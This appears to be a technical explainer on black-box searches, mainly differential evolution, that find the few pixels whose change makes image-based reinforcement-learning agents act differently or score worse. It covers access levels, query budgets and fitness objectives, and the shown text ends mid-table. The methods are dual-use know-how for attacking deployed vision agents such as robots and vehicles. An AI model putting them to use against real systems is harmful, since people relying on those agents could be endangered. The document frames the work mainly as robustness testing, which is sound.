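# Finding sensitive input pixels in vision-based agents with black-box optimisation: differential evolution, its alternatives and query budgets

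## Agents that act on images, and what a tester can see of them

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents observe through images: a program that plays a video game from the screen, a robot arm with a camera, a car that steers from video. Most of them use a neural network to turn the image into an action. A small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a very different output, and for some agents and images, changing a single pixel is enough. A sensitive pixel is one whose change alters the agent's action or lowers the rewards it later collects.

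A tester can calculate which pixels matter most from the network's weights, but without the weights has to search by trial. The tester alters some pixels, submits the image, and uses the agent's response to choose the next alteration. This kind of search is called black-box optimisation. One method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate alterations and makes new ones by adding scaled differences between existing ones. A genetic algorithm, a close relative, recombines its best candidates and changes them at random. The number of trials the tester can run, called the query budget, limits what either method can find.

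### Observation, action, reward

The usual description of such an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives this description for games on the Atari 2600, an old home console, and much of the later work on fooling image-based agents uses the same games. At each step the agent receives an image of the screen and picks a legal action. The emulator, a program that imitates the console, then advances the game and returns the change in score as the reward. The agent's policy is its mapping from observation to action.

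A reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, so training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step *t* to the end of the game:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to the game's natural end. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers use the main Atari test platform and found that they usually evaluate agents by the undiscounted score of an episode. Agents tend to score higher when they train on the discounted sum of rewards, so both discounted and undiscounted sums appear in the literature, sometimes in the same paper.

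The network inside the agent usually outputs more than the chosen action. The deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues built estimates the return that would follow from each legal action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Networks trained by other methods output a probability for each action. Both the estimates and the probabilities are action scores, and whether a tester can read them makes a large difference to the search.

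### What reaches the network

A raw Atari frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted it to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the four most recent frames, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that frames are stacked because a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is going, while several together give its approximate velocity.

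This format is close to the default in *Atari Wrappers* from Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the same 84 by 84 by 4 input. For the game Venture, that work adds a step to the shrinking process because the ordinary process would have smoothed away the dot that represents the player. In images this coarse, an object crucial to the game can be about the size of a pixel. When a search finds a sensitive pixel, it may therefore have exposed a quirk of the network or covered something the agent had good reason to look at.

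The agent normally chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between. A stack of four images therefore covers 16 frames of play, and an episode limit of 27,000 agent steps is 108,000 frames, or half an hour of real time (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019).

The term "one pixel" therefore needs a definition. It can mean one of the 28,224 numbers in the input (0.0035% of them) or one position in the 84 by 84 square (0.014% of the positions), which may be altered in all four layers of the stack. It almost never means one pixel of the original screen, since each processed pixel is computed from several screen pixels. How long a change lasts depends on where it is made. A change to a single frame before stacking stays in the agent's input for four decisions, while a change to the finished stack lasts for only one.

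### Perturbations and their limits

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the observation the agent receives, while the world itself stays the same. In Pong, for example, the real ball keeps moving as before. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), which now also covers work from 2026, distinguishes this from changes to the environment's dynamics, such as altering the speed of nearby cars. It points out that a perturbed observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision. The harm can then grow, because the agent enters situations it would not otherwise have met. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding as the main difference between agents and image classifiers, which label each image separately.

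A tester has to limit the perturbation δ, the change made to the input, because replacing the whole image with noise would defeat any agent and reveal nothing useful. A few-pixel limit, ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, caps the number of pixels that change but not how much each one changes. A small-change limit, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, allows every pixel to change, but by no more than ε. Schott and colleagues relate the few-pixel limit to the failure of individual pixels and the small-change limit to sensor noise.

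*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) more or less began the subject and contains its best-known result on small changes. The researchers perturbed the input of agents trained by three algorithms on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) during play. They used the fast gradient sign method, which needs the network's weights. For each input number, the method calculates whether raising or lowering it would count against the agent's preferred action, then shifts the number by ε in that direction. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut the agent's score by half or more. Agents trained as DQNs were the most susceptible.

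A change of 0.001 is too small to survive being saved in an ordinary image file, which stores brightness in 256 levels about 0.004 apart. The perturbation can therefore work only if someone inserts it inside the agent's own software, after the image file has been read. The result is strong evidence about the network, but much weaker evidence that somebody could fool the agent through its camera.

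Huang and colleagues also tried an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes. At the same ε, this allows a total change equal to turning about 28 pixels from black to white, and the resulting perturbations did more damage than spreading the change thinly. In one Pong example, the best perturbation was a fake ball drawn below the real one, and the agent lost the point. This is close to a few-pixel perturbation, although the limit applies to the total change and not to the number of pixels.

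Accounts differ on who first attacked deep reinforcement learning agents with perturbed inputs. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, credits Huang and colleagues (2017) with the first systematic demonstration, but Schott and colleagues put Behzadan and Munir's work on DQNs, from the same year, ahead of it. The experiments differ somewhat, as *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) describes Behzadan and Munir's perturbations as a way of corrupting an agent while it is still learning. Few-pixel attacks came from work on image classifiers, where Su and colleagues used differential evolution to change a label by altering one pixel. The standard example for agents is in *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which used a genetic algorithm and found that altering a single pixel, about 0.01% of the input, changes a Breakout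 agent's action from right to left.

### Levels of access

What a search can do depends on what it gets back from the agent.

| What the tester can read | What a search can learn from one candidate |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Which direction of change does the most harm, for every pixel at once |
| Action scores | How far the candidate has weakened the preferred action, even if the action has not yet changed |
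| Chosen action only | Whether the action changed |
| Reward only | How well the agent did after the change, once it has played on for a while |

The first row is white-box access and the other three are forms of black-box access. Action scores give a search much more information than the chosen action alone. With scores, the search can identify which of two failed candidates came closer to success and build on it. In a game with a handful of actions, nearly all early candidates look alike if only the chosen action is visible. A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint, so the chosen action alone can show a small effect.

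A reader cannot tell from the label "black-box" alone which row applies. In their black-box experiments, Huang and colleagues in 2017 never queried the target agent to build the perturbation. They assumed an attacker with access to the same simulator, who trains a separate agent there and computes perturbations from that agent's gradients. These perturbations often worked on the target too, but less well the less the attacker knew about how it had been trained. Qu and colleagues assumed that the attacker can submit any input and read the action probabilities. Inkawhich and colleagues assumed an attacker who has access to neither the simulator nor the probabilities, and who intercepts the images and at most eavesdrops on the agent's actions, its rewards, or both. Differential evolution as a per-image search fits the setting of Qu and colleagues, because it must submit many inputs of its own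 and read an output for each.

### Three kinds of cost

The word "query" has the same trouble. It can refer to at least two things, and a third unit is also in use:

- a policy query, one submission of an observation to the agent, answered by an action or by action scores;
- an environment step, one advance of the simulator or of the real world;
- an episode, a whole playthrough, which contains many of both.

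*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025; a different Huang from the 2017 paper) is a good model of how to report query counts. SEBA trains a second network to produce small perturbations (ε = 8/255) against agents that control simulated robots or play Atari games. The attacker can see the agent's actions but not its gradients. The paper reports three separate counts: environment queries during the attacker's training, policy queries during that training, and policy queries per step once the attack is running. The last count is zero for SEBA, but the published settings, 20 rounds of 5,000 real steps each for one part of the training, imply about 100,000 environment steps beforehand.

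A search that tries 100 candidates makes 100 evaluations, but the number of policy queries and environment steps depends on how it judges each candidate. If it uses the action scores on one stored image, it needs 100 policy queries and no environment steps. If it uses the return, it has to play an episode per candidate, which at the 27,000-step limit mentioned above takes up to 2.7 million environment steps and as many policy queries.

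The unit that takes the most time or computation depends on the system. Mnih and colleagues observed that advancing the Atari emulator takes much less computation than having the agent choose an action. I expect the reverse on a physical robot, where every step takes real time and wears the parts. Episodes are the least consistent unit. Machado and colleagues warn against measuring training in episodes because their length varies between games and often grows with the agent's skill. In a search, a successful perturbation may also end the game early. Machado and colleagues also found that researchers do not report frame skipping consistently, which alone can make two step counts differ by a factor of four.

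### Testers and attackers

Most of this literature describes the search as an attack, but the person running it is usually a tester, who has two reasons for it. The first is to evaluate robustness by finding how little has to change before the agent fails. Developers can then train the agent against the perturbations that worked. The second is diagnosis, since the location of the sensitive pixels gives some indication of what the policy relies on, as with the fake ball in Pong. The search does not measure how often an agent would fail by accident, because it looks for the worst place to change a pixel, while a dead pixel in a camera could appear anywhere.

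A tester also has advantages that an attacker lacks. The tester can pause the simulator while the search submits a thousand altered copies of one frame, and can replay the same moment later. At normal Atari speed the agent makes 15 decisions a second, so someone attacking a live game would have about 67 milliseconds for the same work. Inkawhich and colleagues call it rather unrealistic to assume that an attacker has unlimited access to the environment. They give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server running the agent. An intruder might be able to alter the images but not read the actions, which travel back on a separate channel. Finding a sensitive pixel under test conditions therefore reveals a property of the policy, but further argument is needed to show that it poses a security threat.

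*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, counts perturbed observations among the most extensively studied attacks on agents. It also notes that attacks on neural networks in general lack a unified evaluation framework, which makes methods hard to compare. This matters because apparent robustness can depend strongly on the evaluation protocol, a point *ARB4WM* (2026) takes from research on defences. There is little work on the methods most relevant here. Schott and colleagues list dozens of methods, but only two under gradient-free searches applied to the observations of reinforcement-learning agents, and neither is differential evolution. One estimates gradients by finite differences, which means changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. The other is Qu and colleagues' genetic algorithm.

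## Choosing what the search should minimise

A search ranks its candidate perturbations by a single number, the fitness. The most direct choice is the return, but measuring it takes whole episodes of play for each candidate. How close the agent comes to changing its action on one altered image is much quicker to measure, but it ignores how much return the agent would lose by changing. A compromise is to estimate the long-term value of each action and look for perturbations that push the agent towards low-value actions. These three measures can favour different pixels in the same image.

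### The return

Qu and colleagues begin with the return. Over an episode of *T* steps, the tester wants to

minimise Σₜ r(π, sₜ + δₜ), subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ L at every step *t*

where sₜ is the observation, δₜ the perturbation, L its limit, and r(π, sₜ + δₜ) the reward that follows when the policy π acts on the altered observation. The difficulty is that the steps are linked, since each changed action alters the situations the agent meets later.

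Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem an exact form. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. They then added an adversary that shows the agent an altered state ŝ, chosen from a permitted set B(s), while the environment moves on from the true state s. For a fixed agent, the lowest expected return V that any such adversary can force satisfies

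V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The square bracket contains the reward for one move plus the discounted value of continuing under attack. The sums average this total over the next state and over the actions the agent might take when it sees ŝ. The adversary picks the ŝ that makes the average lowest. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges on the true worst case.

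*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) showed that finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the choice of perturbed observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment, so it doesn't need the agent's gradients. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such attackers against four simulated robots that read numerical sensors. The four-legged Ant normally scored 5,687. An attack that changed its actions as much as possible cut this to 1,759, and the learned attacker cut it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

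Images are much harder, because the attacker has to choose a whole picture at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, trained the same kind of attacker on Atari games, and it had almost no effect. A Pong agent that normally won by 21 points still won by 20. With the same number of training steps, their own method, which uses the agent's gradients, made the agent lose by 21. Russo and Proutiere avoided this problem in Pong by describing the screen with four numbers, the positions of the ball and the two bats, and letting the attacker move one object by one pixel. After about 500 episodes of training, the agent was losing by nearly the maximum. Of these studies, this comes closest to a few-pixel search driven by return, but someone had to know in advance which objects mattered.

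The return is sometimes the wrong thing to minimise. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the attacker's reward depend on the state, the action and the agent's reward, and the common choice is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) studies agents that must keep a separate safety cost low, and proposes attacks that maximise that cost. It also proposes an attack that maximises the agent's reward, since for some tasks the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe. A search for low returns would discard a pixel whose change makes a car arrive sooner by driving dangerously.

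### The immediate action

Qu and colleagues replace the return with a quantity the tester can read from one query. Let o be the action the agent prefers on the unaltered image. The search maximises

D(δ) = max over j ≠ o of π(j|s+δ) − π(o|s+δ)

which is the highest score among the other actions minus the score of the original one. (A search written to minimise uses −D.) A positive value guarantees a changed action if the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest score:

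1. If D > 0, some action j ≠ o scores higher than o on the altered image.
2. The agent takes the highest-scoring action, so it does not take o.

If D is negative, the agent still takes o, so the sign of D shows whether the action has changed, except in a tie. Qu and colleagues stop the search at the first positive value. If the agent instead samples its action from the probabilities, a positive D means only that some other action has become more likely than o, and the agent may still take o.

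Earlier work often measured the distance between the action probabilities before and after the change, but this can favour candidates that leave the agent's action the same. Suppose an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. One candidate changes these to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another to 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05. The first moves the probabilities ten times as far (0.80 against 0.08, adding up the absolute changes), but it only makes the original action more likely, while the second changes the action. D correctly ranks the second higher, at +0.03 against −0.85.

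The tester should also check which scores go into D. Qu and colleagues turn a deep Q-network's value estimates into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. This never changes which action comes first, but it can hide progress. Suppose two actions' scores differ by 30 and a candidate narrows the difference to 20. After softmax, D is −1 in both cases in single-precision arithmetic, so it doesn't reflect the improvement. Using the raw scores avoids this.

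### What a changed action costs

Qu and colleagues justify the substitution by appealing to Bellman's principle of optimality, arguing that if the agent was going to act optimally, any changed action must lead to a lower return. But the principle implies a loss only if the original action was optimal and no other action was equally good. In Pong, a bat that moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far end can often get back in time, so the agent loses no points and the two actions are equally good in the long run.

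Trained agents are not optimal either, so changing an action can raise the score. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested several Ant agents, including one trained to be robust. Over 50 episodes per condition, that agent averaged 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under the attack that changes actions as much as possible, a rise too large to put down to chance. Random noise raised the average further, to 4,986.

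Changing the agent's action at every opportunity can also keep it from the worst outcome. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) constructed a small grid in which the best and worst routes both move right from the same square. An attacker that always forces a different action there blocks the worst route. In a second grid, the attacker can choose when to interfere but not which wrong action results, and it still fails to produce the lowest return.

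Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss in return under the best attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities. If no permitted perturbation changes the probabilities in any state, the return cannot fall, but a large change does not imply a large loss. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800, although the return could never fall by more than 200. The bound is therefore useful only when the probabilities change by less than about one percentage point. For a deterministic agent the change is always 0 or 1, so a changed action in even one state makes the bound useless.

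### Aiming at a costly action

Suppose the three actions in the earlier example have the following long-term values, where each value is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and then plays normally.

| Action | Long-term value | Probability on the unaltered image | Loss if taken | Gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | none |
| B | 9.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
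| C | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 |

A search on D will most likely find a switch to B and then stop. The agent would lose 0.5 by switching to B and 10 by switching to C, but the probability gap for C is nine times as wide as for B.

To go after C, the tester can use a targeted objective, which for a chosen action c is

D_c(δ) = π(c|s+δ) − max over j ≠ c of π(j|s+δ)

Sun and colleagues use this form for deterministic agents. The targeted objective changes which candidates survive. Suppose one candidate gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28, and another gives 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02. Both switch the agent to B, so either would end an untargeted search. With C as the target, they score −0.14 and −0.48, and the search continues from the first. Since one query returns the scores of every action, the tester can calculate D_c for all possible targets without further queries and record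 any switch found along the way, although the population can still pursue only one target at a time.

The evidence is mixed on whether the search should weaken the agent's preferred action or push the agent towards the action with the lowest value. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on deep Q-networks playing seven Atari games, with very small changes to every pixel. Weakening the preferred action did more damage in six of the seven. In Pong it cut the agent's score from 21 to −10, while aiming at the lowest-value action cut it only to 14. Qiaoben and colleagues found the opposite in three of four games when they used a ten-step optimiser, though they ran only five episodes per test and limited the perturbations differently. A plausible explanation for Sun and colleagues' result is that tiny changes often can't make the agent choose the lowest-value action, and a failed attempt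 leaves its choice unchanged.

Both groups did better by learning which action to target. Qiaoben and colleagues first trained a separate "deceptive" policy to score as badly as possible, then perturbed the images so that the agent would imitate it. Their Space Invaders agent normally scored 509. Pushing it towards the lowest-value action cut this to 96, and making it imitate the deceptive policy cut it to 0. Training the deceptive policy requires a simulator but not the agent's weights. The second stage used gradients, but a black-box search could in principle replace them. None of these comparisons involved few-pixel perturbations, so it is unclear how much a targeted objective would help there.

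Targeting requires an estimate of each action's value. If the agent is a deep Q-network and the tester can read its outputs, those outputs provide the estimates, although they may be poor for actions the agent rarely takes. For other agents, a tester with a simulator can save the state, force each action in turn, and let the agent play on undisturbed. A perturbation that lasts for one decision affects the future only through the action it produces, so with three actions the tester needs to estimate only three returns, however many candidates the search tries. At 200 episodes each, that takes 600 episodes, whereas measuring 400 candidates separately would take 80,000. A perturbation that stays in place, such as a dead pixel, can alter many decisions, so this method does not work for it.

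A third option is to learn the values by watching the agent play, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2020 with an attack they call Robust Sarsa. The search should minimise the value, in the true situation, of the action that the altered image provokes. Minimising the value of the altered image instead is a mistake, because it finds pictures of bad situations, which may not change the action at all. In their experiments on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, an agent that normally scored 4,620 still scored 4,589 under this mistaken objective. Maximising the change in action lowered the score to 4,469, and Robust Sarsa lowered it to 914.

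With no value estimates at all, a tester can use the agent's own probabilities as a guide. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proved that if the policy is optimal and its probabilities are proportional to e^(Q/μ), where Q is an action's long-term value and μ a positive constant for that state, then minimising the expected value is equivalent to maximising

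−Σₐ π(a|s+δ) log π(a|s)

The search treats an action as bad if the agent gave it a low probability. In the example, the weights −log π(a|s) for A, B and C are 0.69, 0.80 and 3.00, so the search would prefer C by a wide margin. This is the right choice here because the example roughly fits Wang's assumption, with μ around 4.5. But a real agent may give a low probability to a good action that it seldom tried in training.

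Averages of this kind can mislead the search when the agent is deterministic. A candidate that gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 lowers the expected value from 9.275 to 6.9, but the agent still takes A and loses nothing. A candidate that switches the agent to B, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, lowers it only to 9.25. For a deterministic agent, the tester should therefore use the targeted gap, or count a candidate's expected loss only once the action has changed.

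### When only the action is visible

If the tester sees only which action the agent picked from a short list, a candidate's fitness on one frame is either 0 or 1. Until a candidate scores 1, the search is no better than guessing.

For an agent that chooses at random, the tester can submit the same image repeatedly and count how often the agent takes each action. Telling a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.45, with a difference of two standard errors, takes about 800 queries per candidate. A deterministic agent gives the same answer every time, so the tester can instead apply the candidate to 50 stored frames and count how many actions change. This gives a score from 0 to 50 for 50 queries, but it favours pixels that matter in many situations and can miss one that is disastrous in a single frame. The tester can also add slight random noise to the altered image and measure how often the action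 changes, on the assumption that it will change more often for candidates near success.

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the tester can rank candidates by how far they move the action. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues maximised

(π(s) − π(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(ŝ))

where π(s) is the agent's average action and Σ describes how widely its actions normally vary. Dividing by Σ stops a component with a large range from dominating the total. To aim at a particular action, the tester minimises the distance to it. What is missing is any equivalent of D > 0. A steering angle nearly always changes a little, so the tester has to decide in advance how large a change counts as a failure.

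Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that objectives based on one sampled action are weak for continuous control. The sample is partly chance, and the agent can often choose a neighbouring action that does the same job. They measure how little the two whole distributions of actions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya distance,

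−ln ∫ √(π(a|ŝ) π(a|s)) da

They tested it with full access to the network on three simulated driving tasks that used sensor inputs. In the button-reaching task, it lowered the average reward from 9.15 to 5.38, while the strongest rival method lowered it to 6.55. In the goal-reaching task, the margin was much smaller (19.97 against 20.34) and within the reported variation.

This is decent evidence against relying on single samples, but the choice of distance may matter less for an evolutionary search. If the agent's actions follow a normal distribution whose spread does not depend on the image, the Bhattacharyya distance is one eighth of the expression that Zhang and colleagues maximised. Differential evolution only uses which candidate scores better, so it would find the same pixels with either measure.

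### Noise in measured returns

A deterministic network gives the same scores for the same image every time. Returns vary from episode to episode, because games have random starts and random events, and some agents also choose their actions at random. If single-episode returns have standard deviation σ, the average of M independent episodes has a standard error of

σ / √M

When the tester compares two candidates, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/M). If σ = 100 and the candidates' true returns differ by 20 points, the tester needs M = 200 episodes per candidate for that difference to equal two standard errors. The better candidate then comes out ahead about 98% of the time. With one episode each, the tester would rank the two wrongly about 44% of the time. At 200 episodes per candidate, measuring a population of ten once takes 2,000 episodes.

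In a study of three Atari games, Wang averaged each reported return over 2,500 episodes, with 50 episodes for each of ten random seeds on each of five separately trained agents. Running that many episodes is reasonable for a final figure but impractical for ranking hundreds of candidates.

Shared random seeds can reduce the cost. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator, so two episodes with the same seed get the same random start and the same sequence of random draws. The tester plays both candidates on seed 1, both on seed 2, and so on, and averages the differences within each pair. An unusually hard start then lowers both scores and largely cancels out. If the paired returns have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference becomes

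σ √(2(1 − ρ) / M)

At a correlation of 0.8, each candidate needs 40 episodes instead of the 200. The gain shrinks once the two candidates lead the agent into different situations, because the same random draws then affect different events. It is therefore largest for comparisons over a short stretch of play soon after the perturbation. With a small fixed set of seeds, the search may find a pixel that does harm only in those episodes. The tester can guard against this by changing the seeds each generation and remeasuring the surviving candidates on the new ones. A physical robot has no seed to share, and the best substitute is to return it to the same starting position for each candidate.

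## Running differential evolution step by step

Once the tester has a fitness to minimise, differential evolution needs little else. The method grew out of a search over strings of bits that Kenneth Price had been using to fit a difficult polynomial, with very slow progress. According to the textbook *Differential Evolution* (Price, Storn and Lampinen, 2005), he switched to ordinary numbers and arithmetic, then discovered that the differences between existing candidates make good search steps. Storn and Price published the first results in a technical report (1995) and the now standard version in a journal article (1997), both with the main title *Differential Evolution*.

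### One generation from start to finish

Each candidate is a list of D numbers, and the population holds NP candidates. The 1997 algorithm, with a repair step added for pixels (step 4), runs as follows:

1. Draw NP candidates at random, uniformly over the whole permitted range, and measure the fitness of each.
2. Mutation: take one candidate as the target, x. Pick three others at random, a, b and c, and combine them into a mutant, v = a + F(b − c). The scale factor F sets how much of the difference to add.
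3. Crossover: build a trial candidate, u, by taking each of its numbers from either the mutant or the target. The rule is uⱼ = vⱼ if randⱼ ≤ CR or j = j\*, and uⱼ = xⱼ otherwise. Here randⱼ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, CR is the crossover rate, and j\* is a randomly chosen position that always comes from the mutant.
4. Repair: clip any number that has left its permitted range, and round a copy of the trial to whole numbers for the next step.
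5. Selection: measure the trial's fitness. If it is lower than the target's, the trial takes the target's place in the next generation. Otherwise the target stays.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with every candidate as the target. That completes one generation, and the next begins unless a stopping rule applies.

Step 2 needs a target and three other candidates, so NP must be at least 4. A tester who already has a promising candidate can instead create the initial population by adding normally distributed noise to it.

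In differential evolution, each trial competes only with its own target. A poor candidate survives until one of its own trials beats it, and a trial that is better than most of the population is still discarded if its target is better. This keeps the population varied for longer than in many evolutionary methods, which select the best candidates from the whole population and let their offspring soon crowd out the rest.

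The differences in step 2 set the size of the search steps automatically. At first the candidates are far apart, so the differences are large and the search covers a wide area. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences shrink and the search becomes local. Price and colleagues illustrate this on a function of two variables with several minima. By generation 12 the differences had formed three clusters, one of short steps that search around a minimum and two of long steps that jump between the two main minima. By generation 34 the search had found the lowest point.

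For a single image, the search can naturally stop at the first candidate with D > 0, where D is the score gap defined earlier, not the number of parameters. A tester who wants the most harmful pixel can keep going after that. The search also needs a limit on the total number of generations, and it can stop early after a set number of generations without an accepted trial. Price and colleagues warn against setting that number too low, because long periods without improvement are perhaps more common in differential evolution than in other evolutionary methods.

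### The base candidate and the three settings

Storn and Price label variants with a short code. The version above is DE/rand/1/bin: the base a is a random candidate, the mutant adds one difference, and crossover decides on each number separately. The main alternative, best/1, always starts from the best candidate so far:

v = x_best + F(b − c)

According to Price and colleagues, best/1 usually converges faster than rand/1 at the same population size and is less likely to stall, but it is less likely to find the true optimum. In the 1995 report, a close relative of best/1, which moves the target most of the way to the best candidate before adding a difference, gave mixed results. With settings tuned for each method, this variant needed 12,804 evaluations on a ten-variable function with many local minima, where rand/1 needed 22,167, but it needed 254,824 on the hardest polynomial problem,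 where rand/1 needed 165,680. In a pixel search, best/1 makes every trial a variation on the best pixel so far, which suits a tester who wants one working perturbation quickly. For finding several separate sensitive pixels, rand/1 is the better choice.

Storn and Price recommend a population of 5 to 10 times the number of parameters. A grey pixel has three parameters (two coordinates and a brightness), so that means 15 to 30 candidates. This is probably too few, because the rule came from test functions in which most points give some hint of where to search next. Thirty candidates would start from at most 30 of the 7,056 positions in an 84 by 84 image. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used 400 candidates for five parameters. But with a fixed query budget, a larger population leaves fewer generations to improve it.

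A good starting value for F is 0.5. Storn and Price found values below 0.4 or above 1 only occasionally effective, and advise raising F or NP if the population converges too early. Exactly 1 is a poor choice, because a + (b − c) then equals b + (a − c), which halves the number of different mutants. There is also a lower limit. Price and colleagues describe a calculation by Daniela Zaharie for a population on a completely flat fitness landscape, where nothing favours one candidate over another. The population still shrinks if F is below

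F_crit = √((1 − CR/2) / NP)

With CR = 1 this gives 0.13 for 30 candidates and 0.035 for 400. Selection narrows the population further, so real searches need more. For 50 candidates and CR = 0.2 the formula gives 0.134, but the smallest reliable value on three test functions was about 0.3. (Zaharie's version of the algorithm also multiplied F by a random number, so the limit is only approximate for the standard one.)

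CR controls how many numbers change at once. At CR = 0 the trial differs from its target in one number, while at CR = 1 it is the mutant. Price and colleagues recommend about 0.2 when each number affects the fitness independently and 0.9 or more when the numbers depend on one another. A pixel's numbers depend strongly on one another, since a brightness of 255 may be harmful at one position and make no difference at the next.

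### Encoding one pixel

The simplest encoding of a grey pixel is (x, y, value), with x and y from 0 to 83 and value from 0 to 255. Suppose step 2 picks the base (20, 30, 200) and the pair (50, 10, 255) and (40, 40, 55). With F = 0.5, the mutant is

(20, 30, 200) + 0.5 [(50, 10, 255) − (40, 40, 55)] = (20, 30, 200) + (5, −15, 100) = (25, 15, 300)

No pixel can be brighter than 255, so clipping gives (25, 15, 255), a white pixel in column 25 and row 15.

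Let the target be (60, 44, 120), with CR = 1. The tester sets the pixel at (25, 15) to white in the original image and submits the result to the agent. Suppose the score gap D is −0.20 for this image and was −0.35 for the target. Neither pixel changes the action, but the new one comes closer, so it replaces the target. With CR = 0.5, the trial might instead have kept the target's row and become (25, 44, 255). That white pixel is 29 rows further down, perhaps on a different object, so the trial may well lose the mutant's advantage.

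Clipping, which sets a number to the limit it has crossed, is simple, but Price and colleagues advise against it because many candidates then share the same value and their differences become less varied. They suggest a random value between the base and the limit, which in the example would be a brightness between 200 and 255. Clipping brightness is still defensible because black and white are the strongest changes available and the tester wants to try them. Clipping coordinates is harder to justify because it places many candidates on the edge of the image.

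Differential evolution can produce fractional pixel positions. Half the difference between columns 20 and 31, for example, is 5.5, so candidates must be rounded before evaluation. A tester who stores the rounded values loses the small differences that let the search move gradually. Price and colleagues therefore keep the unrounded numbers in the population and round only a copy for evaluation. Two different candidates, such as (25.2, 15.1, 254.8) and (24.9, 15.3, 255.0), can then produce the same image. If the agent is deterministic, the tester can store its earlier outputs to avoid repeating a query.

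Identical images also produce ties. Storn and Price's 1997 rule keeps the target when the trial has equal fitness, but the textbook version accepts the trial. The choice matters on a plateau, an area where every candidate has the same fitness. If tied trials never replace their targets, the population cannot spread across the plateau and may never reach its edge. When the tester sees only the agent's chosen action, nearly the whole search takes place on a plateau, so accepting tied trials is the better rule.

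### Several pixels, colour and stacked frames

For a colour image, a candidate describes each pixel it changes with five numbers, (x, y, red, green, blue). It lists multiple pixels one after another, so five pixels take 25 numbers. If two of them have the same position, the later one overwrites the earlier, and the candidate harmlessly changes fewer pixels than the limit allows.

The order of the pixels causes more trouble. Suppose one candidate lists (10, 10, 255) and then (70, 60, 0), while another lists the same two pixels in reverse. They produce the same image, yet their difference is

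(−60, −50, 255, 60, 50, −255)

With F = 0.5, adding this difference moves the pixels of a third candidate by 30 columns and 25 rows, even though the first two candidates contain the same pixels in a different order. Five pixels can be listed in 120 different orders, so the population may never converge even when its candidates describe similar images. Sorting each candidate's pixels by row and column partly fixes this, but it fails when a small movement changes the sorted order. Pairing each pixel with the nearest one in the other candidate before subtracting avoids most of the problem and requires some extra computation but no extra queries.

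An agent that receives a stack of four frames gives the tester a further choice:

| Encoding of one position | What it represents |
|---|---|
| (x, y, value), applied to all four frames | A camera pixel stuck at one brightness |
| (x, y, frame, value) | A change to one frame inside a single input |
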